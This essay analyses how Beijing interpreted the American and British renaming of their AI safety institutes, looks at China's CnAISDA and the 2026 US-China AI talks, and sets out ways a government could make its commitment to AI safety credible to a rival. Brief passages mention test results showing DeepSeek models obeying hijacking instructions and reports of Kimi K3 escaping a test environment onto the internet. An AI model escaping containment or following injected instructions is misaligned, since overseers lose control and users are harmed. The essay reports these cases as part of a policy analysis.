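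A senior researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities, made a similar argument in a December 2024 essay summarized by Concordia AI. The researcher rejects developing AI first and governing it later, but also lists developing it more slowly than other countries among AI's dangers to national security. The essay predates the changes to the American center, so it cannot be a reaction to them. But it suggests that a reader who shares this outlook would worry less about the missing word "safety" in the center's mandate than about the goal of American "dominance", which on this view is itself a threat to Chinese security.

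### What silence can and cannot show

Chinese officials may have said nothing publicly about the renamings because they thought them trivial. They may also have thought them important but seen no advantage in complaining, or raised the matter in private. Knowing when Beijing does comment publicly helps to choose between these explanations.

Beijing responds publicly when Washington threatens Chinese companies. After Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, American officials accused the company of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and threatened investigations and sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

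On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation in an advisory. They named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. By the next day, China's Commerce Ministry had called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" (Associated Press, 2026). The Foreign Ministry replied just as quickly, and its spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's AI to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

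Renaming a small office threatened none of these companies. Beijing would probably have stayed quiet about it whether it thought the United States had stopped caring about dangerous AI or thought nothing had changed, so its silence is weak evidence of which it believed.

China presents itself abroad as the responsible party in AI governance, and the American government's removal of the word "safety" from its institute's name would seem to help that campaign. If Chinese officials really made no use of the change, they probably didn't consider it very important, or they had bigger things to discuss with Washington and did not want a quarrel.

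### Reactions to American tests of Chinese models

Beijing had more to object to in the American center's evaluations than in its name. In NIST's announcement of the 2025 report on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task. A cheap OpenAI model also matched the best DeepSeek model's results at 35% lower cost on average.

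Even so, no official Chinese reply to that report has been documented. The report damaged a company's reputation but imposed no penalty, and a ministry's reply would have drawn more attention to the results. The contrast with their response on distillation suggests that Chinese officials react to what Washington may do next and often leave criticism unanswered.

CAISI and DeepSeek next disagreed over how DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked against American models. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with much newer American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported both claims and remarked that the center "likely has its own political agenda". A Chinese official is unlikely to assume the center is neutral when even a Western technology site doubts it. That doubt applies more to Lutnick's presentation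 and the choice of tests than to the measurements, which DeepSeek could check.

The September advisory may have deepened that distrust. The center had already published evaluations of models from three of the four companies the advisory named (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai). The center did not sign the advisory, but a reader in Beijing could easily take it and the evaluations for parts of one campaign, and would then stop treating the center's reports as evidence of concern about AI safety. No Chinese official is on record as drawing that connection.

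### Foreign verdicts on CnAISDA

Foreign judgments of China's association are easier to find, but still few. In the Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues conclude that government backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation" and describe the association as the party's way into important conversations. But they think the association's leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe.

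The wish to participate explains the launch in Paris, the website in English and the lack of a visible budget. But it is compatible with concern about AI, because most of the strongest models are American and a Chinese government that feared losing control of AI would also need to take part in foreign discussions. Singer and colleagues accept that possibility and point to signs of growing worry among China's top leaders. In March 2025 China's ambassador in Washington compared AI development to opening Pandora's box, and in April the official account of a Politburo study session included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

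They also proposed treating the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as a test of whether senior leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. Three months after the conference, their AI Frontiers article "Is China Serious About AI Safety?" gave a mixed answer. They called CnAISDA a "critical indicator" of the influence of China's safety community, but found that it had taken little substantive action against risks on a global scale. They also found that safety still came second to development and growth in Chinese policy at home and abroad.

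The researchers report that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them. Compliance was patchy around the world, though, so this is weak evidence about China in particular. The researchers say it would be stronger evidence that Chinese leaders were paying attention to frontier risks if CnAISDA took on domestic work.

The newsletter Geopolitechs was more skeptical from the start. It described CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat, "not even a concrete organization", and said a list of famous members would probably not mean much without authority or resources. It suggested that the loose structure might mean the government had not decided what it wanted. An equally plausible explanation is that the government did not want to favor one institution over the others.

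Academics launched CnAISDA, so senior officials' statements are better evidence of how worried the leadership is. At Davos in January 2025, three weeks before the launch, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, and promised that China would not compete recklessly. Concordia AI notes that top officials seldom use the phrase for specific risks, and that in finance its use has coincided with government action. The promise was easy to make, particularly for a country that was behind, but it came from one of China's seven most powerful politicians.

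Neither the American nor the British government has a documented public verdict on CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues expected "minimal U.S. appetite" for working with it. The closest thing to an official American act against it is the export restriction on one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which officials justified on military grounds. Claims that Washington regards CnAISDA as a diplomatic front likely come from a handful of think tank researchers.

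### The talks of autumn 2026

Governments' actions can reveal conclusions they have not stated. More than a year after the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, the two governments agreed to talk about AI dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, 2026. *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (eNCA, 2026) reports that economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns there. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

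Within a week the presidents had met and both parts of the plan had gone ahead. The two countries agreed to set up the incident channel (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026), and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

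Beijing's willingness to discuss AI risks with Washington after the renaming is only weak evidence that it had not taken the renaming as proof of American indifference. A government that thought its rival was reckless would have more reason to want a warning when one of the rival's models escaped its control. Beijing would be about as likely to agree to an incident channel whichever way it had read the renaming.

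China also had other reasons to agree to the talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September exchanges within consultations on trade and the economy, where each side wanted things unrelated to AI. In the months before the talks, officials in both capitals had also seen much stronger models and the dispute over distillation. Any of these could have mattered more than the June 2025 name change.

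Neither institute has a known part in the talks, which the Treasury Department led for the United States and a vice premier led for China. As late as November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Someone will have to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. The American center would be a natural choice because it just published guidance on AI incidents, but no one has publicly assigned it the job. CnAISDA's founders created it to speak for China abroad, but public accounts did not mention it when the subject reached the presidents.

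### A domestic message read as a foreign one

Foreign readers of an announcement tend to overlook its domestic audience. Kyle's written statement to Parliament presented the British renaming as part of the government's Plan for Change, a domestic program, alongside a promise to protect citizens from crime. Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship made sense to American companies and voters who resented the previous administration's rules. In *From safety to secure innovation*, Carvao found the language of the statement "somewhat contradictory" even as domestic policy, and it would be even stranger as a signal to Beijing.

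The DeepSeek evaluation is a more dangerous example because it was about a Chinese company. Two months earlier, Senator Young's office (2025) had written to Lutnick asking him to look for backdoors in Chinese open-source models and to explain how he would use the center for such work. Trump's AI Action Plan had also called for tests of Chinese models, and Lutnick's announcement began by thanking Trump for the plan. A Chinese official who took "American AI dominates" as a taunt would have missed that Lutnick was reporting success to the president and Congress.

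Even if Lutnick was addressing a domestic audience, the same evaluation could discourage foreign customers from using DeepSeek. An analyst should therefore separate the speaker's motive from the effect, and draw conclusions about the priority given to safety only from the motive.

People outside China risk making the opposite mistake with CnAISDA by reading its call for warning thresholds as a rule that Chinese developers must obey. The call appeared in an English text presented in Paris and was meant for foreigners.

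### Expecting the other side's institutes to work like one's own

After the Third Plenum, many Western observers wrongly expected China to create a body that would test frontier models, because Britain and the United States had built such bodies. Fu's comparison of CnAISDA with foreign institutes encouraged the same expectation. Readers who share it may conclude from CnAISDA's lack of a budget that nobody in China tests for severe risks, although several of its members do.

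It is just as easy to misjudge the status of the people involved. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese academics are often a main channel for policy ideas and advise senior leaders, and that university presidents are generally party officials. Americans will underrate Andrew Yao's access to power if they dismiss him as only a professor, but will overrate what the leadership has accepted if they take everything he says about extinction as the party's view.

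Chinese observers could make the opposite mistake of assuming that an American government body speaks for the president. In 2026 the White House restricted the center's publications and made major decisions about models with little regard for its tests. Observers could also misread statements from Congress. In his August letter, Khanna used the center's findings on Kimi K3, and reports that the model had escaped a testing environment onto the open internet, to demand closer scrutiny of Chinese AI. The letter came from a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and reads like a plan of action, but Khanna belongs to the opposition and could not order the center to do anything.

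A practical safeguard is to find out who can overrule an institute and whether they have done so. It is public knowledge that the White House can overrule the American center and has done so. There is no documented case of anyone in the Chinese government following or rejecting CnAISDA's advice.

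## How a government could make such a change believable to a rival

A government that renames or reorganizes its institute may want its rival to know that it still takes severe risks seriously. Saying so is easy, even for a government indifferent to those risks, so it also has to do something that such a government would avoid. It has at least six options.

### Six options in order of cost

The options run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

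| Option | What it costs | How the government could back out | What the rival can check | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the change privately beforehand | Officials' time, and embarrassment if it leaks | Contradict it at any time | Whether later events match | The domestic motive |
| Keep safety duties in the mandate | Criticism if the work lapses | Rewrite the text | The text, then the published work | Which risks worry officials |
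| Fund several years ahead | The money | Cut a later budget | Budget documents and hiring | The rough size of the program |
| Put the institute into law | Bargaining and legislative time | Repeal the law, or neglect it | The law, the votes and any public reports | Whatever those reports contain |
| Publish tests of domestic models | Anger from companies, perhaps lost sales | Stop publishing, though old results remain | The results, and some tests if it can use the model | Flaws in the country's own models, and how advanced they are |
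| Test jointly with the rival | Specialists' time, and political attacks at home | End the project | Nearly everything in the shared test | Test methods and their gaps |

A private explanation is more useful if it includes predictions the rival can check. For example, a diplomat could say that the team studying loss of control will keep its staff and publish new results by March. The rival could then catch the government if it was lying, which it couldn't do if the diplomat said only that the government still cares about safety. Patell and Guest add that regular talks let a government find out whether the rival believes it, and that the two sides would need the same channel to negotiate anything stronger.

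A mandate is a weak signal, but it helps if the mandate names the most important risk, loss of control. The American center's mandate allows work on that risk only by implication. One added sentence could name it explicitly, and a rival would notice if a later government removed that sentence.

Britain has already committed four years of funding to its institute. American officials would find this harder, because Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time and often late. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's account, notes that stopgap funding expires on December 11, 2026, and that levels for the new year are still unsettled. If an administration promised its center four years of funding, keeping that promise would depend on future votes in Congress.

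Publishing tests of domestic models probably gives a rival the most reassurance relative to the secrets it exposes, because a government indifferent to safety would rarely embarrass its own companies. The main danger is that companies, which share their models voluntarily, could stop doing so. Publishing would also show the rival how capable those models are, but the government can limit this by reporting which safeguards failed and what the developer fixed, without explaining how to repeat the attack.

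Joint testing exposes more, but two rivals could reduce the exposure by starting with an open-weight model that both can already download. Mistrust and American export controls would still hinder joint testing, and so might the bill that Congress is considering for the American center.

### The bill to put the American center into law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18 with a Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and three other members. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) notes that the bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The new name seems to have received little attention. In the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026),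 the text that members worked from, the entry for the table of contents still has the center's previous name.

Under that text, the center would make voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems for risks to national and economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could run both classified and unclassified tests. Its director would take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which would give the center more influence than it had in 2026. The Commerce Department would also report to Congress every year on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages.

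Other clauses would reassure a rival much less. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to. Officials could not publish information from a company without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. It is unclear whether these restrictions would cover the center's own test results. The center would have no power to regulate or enforce anything, so it could not stop a release.

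Congress has also been dropping the word "safety". The House Science Committee's page on an earlier bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), describes its purpose as leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 bill's title mentions only evaluating AI systems. But the committee's record of the June session lists three additions that matter more than the title: standards for AI agents, research on interpreting how models work, and a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. The last concerns one of the main ways people might lose control of AI.

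Members agreed much more easily that the center should exist than on how much to spend on it, and a rival learns less from their unanimous vote because they put off the question of larger funding. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would have to vote separately to supply the money. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew that proposal and another to lift a limit of 15 on experts hired under special pay rules. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said that funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but he did not want to endanger the bill.

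Although the bill would make the center more durable, it could also make joint testing with China, one of the six options, less likely. The Office of Congresswoman Foushee (2026) highlighted the center's authority to work with other countries' safety institutes. That authority excludes institutes in a "foreign adversary", a legal category that includes China. The exclusion only withholds permission, but a cautious director would probably treat it as a ban.

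None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and no floor vote has been documented since. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, the committee's senior Democrat hoped that the House would take them up before this Congress ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills die. The 2024 bill also got through committee and went no further. Supporters could also use a June discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which has its own section on the center, or a bill that four senators from both parties introduced in February, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026).

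Even if the bill passed, it would bind a later government only loosely. The center's legal basis would expire after five years. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, that basis would lapse less than three months into the last year for which the bill authorizes money. Congress could repeal it sooner by an ordinary vote. A president could also weaken the center without a vote by leaving the director's job empty, requesting little money and publishing nothing. Officials could narrow the center's work by changing the definition of a "covered" AI system, which the bill leaves to them. The Trump administration largely dismantled the aid agency USAID without a repeal, even though Congress had written the agency into law in 1998.

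So a statute protects an institute's existence better than its work. The statute still has some value as a signal, because legislators, journalists and courts can compare what officials do with what the law requires. A rival would learn more from a law that required publication and guaranteed funding than from this one.

### Why restraint is hard to prove

Patell and Guest examine a promise even harder to believe than a promise of caution. They imagine that the United States gains a "decisive strategic advantage" from AI, meaning that it can get its way in every contest of power indefinitely. They doubt this is possible, but a rival that feared it might attack first. The United States could lower that risk by showing restraint, which they define as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if it could. Restraint differs from safety priority because a government could be very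 careful about accidents and still want to dominate its rivals. But both depend on what a government will do later, when the temptation is greater.

One obstacle is the "power shift" problem, which is that a promise made today has to hold after the country making it has become much stronger. A penalty that looks enormous now might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and other states would also find it harder to punish that country. The people in charge may also change, which is called the "type-shift" problem.

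Spending money in advance doesn't solve this, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being believed. In the model, State A is either restrained or aggressive, only A knows which, and State B must decide whether to attack before A becomes too strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a war would cost each side 20, and that an aggressive A would gain 100 by dominating B later, while a restrained A would gain nothing. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid the war and an aggressive A up to 120, so paying wouldn't show B that A is restrained.

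A penalty for breaking the promise can make it believable even if B can't tell which kind of state it faces. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive A still comes out 70 ahead by dominating B, so it breaks its word. If the penalty is more than 100, even an aggressive A keeps its word.

For an institute, the equivalent would be a rule that heavily penalized officials for releasing a model that had failed its tests. Such a rule could reassure even a rival that thought the government was insincere, if the government could not quietly repeal it.

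Patell and Guest suggest several measures for restraint, of which the early ones need only political will and the later ones need new technology:

- Appoint military and political leaders whose careers show restraint in using force.
- Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave, and make any change to them go through a public process.
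- Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and close gaps in the rules on reporting covert action.
- House a large stock of AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. Americans could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.
- Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or systems that disable important American assets after an American first strike.

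All of these measures have weaknesses. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse a type of request reliably, and a system that did refuse might help to build a successor that didn't. An aggressive United States might take its chips back by force. Either side might trick a defensive weapon into misjudging whether an attack had happened. The authors accept that the last two measures lie far outside current policy. They don't claim that any single step would be enough, but they hope that several together might be.

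They also warn that reassurance can backfire. New limits on AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons are close. A government that suddenly gave its institute emergency powers could cause the same alarm unless it explained what prompted the change.

### What a civilian institute cannot reveal

A skeptic in Beijing could accept every published test result and still object that the tests don't cover secret military programs. The American center leads only unclassified testing. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in special access programs, and the defense secretary can limit reports on some of them to a few leaders and staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees. Most members of Congress may therefore not know what such a program does, and a foreign analyst is unlikely to find out from a civilian institute.

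Patell and Guest argue that a rival that wanted proof would need to know that the AI systems it can see are harmless and that no others exist. To rule out hidden data centers, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States, and no testing institute does anything like that.

They reply that a rival may not need proof. It is probably unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether American leaders would use it to destroy other states. Suppose a rival puts these at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the previous ones are true. The chance that all three are true is then 10%. Evidence that cut the last figure to 20% would cut that chance to 5%, which would be enough if the rival would consider attacking only above 8%. But if the rival were certain of the first two points, the same evidence would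 cut the chance from 40% to 20%, which is still too high to prevent an attack.

The same reasoning applies to how highly a government prioritizes safety. Suppose the analyst who gives a government a 40% chance of being high-priority thinks 60% of high-priority governments would publish damaging tests of their own companies' models, but only 20% of low-priority ones would. Seeing such tests raises the analyst's estimate to 67%. If the analyst suspects that some low-priority governments would publish the same tests to distract from a secret program, and so raises the second figure to 40%, the estimate rises only to 50%. If the analyst thinks low-priority governments would publish just as often as high-priority ones, the estimate stays at 40%.

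Civilian tests also cover part of what a military uses. The Pentagon has made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a flaw in a commercial model may turn up in a military system built on it. Chinese military researchers already seem to assume a close connection. Patell and Guest cite a finding that these researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

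The reply is persuasive about the models that companies release, since an institute can see most of what matters about them. It is much weaker about secret weapons. The governments with the most to hide about such weapons also have the most reason to run an impressive civilian institute, and rivals know this. A government can make its assurances somewhat more believable by bringing defense officials into the talks. Patell and Guest suggest the under secretary of defense for policy, who helps to oversee special access programs. That official could lie, but would at least know the answers to a rival's questions.

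### A renaming for domestic reasons

Suppose a new government wants to rename its AI Safety Institute the National AI Testing Center because voters associate "safety" with the last government's regulations. The government doesn't plan to do less about severe risks, and it wants its rival to know that.

About two months before the change, officials should list every task the institute does and mark which ones will change. If the minister also wants to drop some work, announcing the new name and the cut separately makes each easier to interpret, but admitting the cut matters more than the timing. Britain promised that its institute's work wouldn't change and then dropped the work on bias, which made a mostly true assurance easy to attack. If officials can't agree on which tasks will survive, more than the name is changing, and they shouldn't tell the rival otherwise.

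Two weeks before the change, a diplomat explains it to the rival. The diplomat could safely say "We are modernizing the institute", but that would give the rival no information. Saying "The minister dislikes the old name because the opposition chose it" would be more believable because it would embarrass the minister if it leaked. The diplomat should bring a translation of the new name and an explanation of any word that could mislead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the American change of vocabulary opened with "Ushering in Super Intelligence", which a foreign reader could take for news of a breakthrough. It is a bad sign if the rival asks about staff and money and the diplomat has no answer.

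On the day of the announcement, the government publishes the old and new mandates side by side. The minister's speech is a harder choice, because a promise to free the country's companies and beat foreign competitors would please the audience at home, but foreign newspapers would quote it ahead of anything in the mandate. If the minister insists on making that promise, the private explanation to the rival will have been largely wasted.

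Within six months of the change, the government should do something that a government indifferent to AI safety would avoid. It could commit several years of funding to the institute or publish unfavorable test results for a domestic model. Publishing is quicker where legislators control the budget. The plan is failing if companies repeatedly get publication delayed, or if the institute publishes tests only of the rival's models.

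The invented figures from earlier show how these steps combine. The renaming alone lowers the rival's estimate of the probability that the government gives safety high priority from 40% to 25%. If the rival accepts the domestic explanation, the estimate falls only to 36%. A published test that is twice as likely to come from a government that gives safety high priority as from one that doesn't then raises the estimate to 53%. Without the explanation, the same test would only return the estimate to 40%.

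The government then has to find out what the rival concluded. It can't infer much if the rival says nothing about the change, but it should worry if the rival's officials cite the new name when they cancel a meeting or loosen their own rules, or if the rival's testers stop answering messages. Patell and Guest warn that a government may not learn that its reassurance has failed until it is too late, so officials should ask the rival directly at the next meeting. If the rival is alarmed, the government would do better to publish another test or invite the rival's testers to join one than to restore the old name, which would be as easy as dropping it was.
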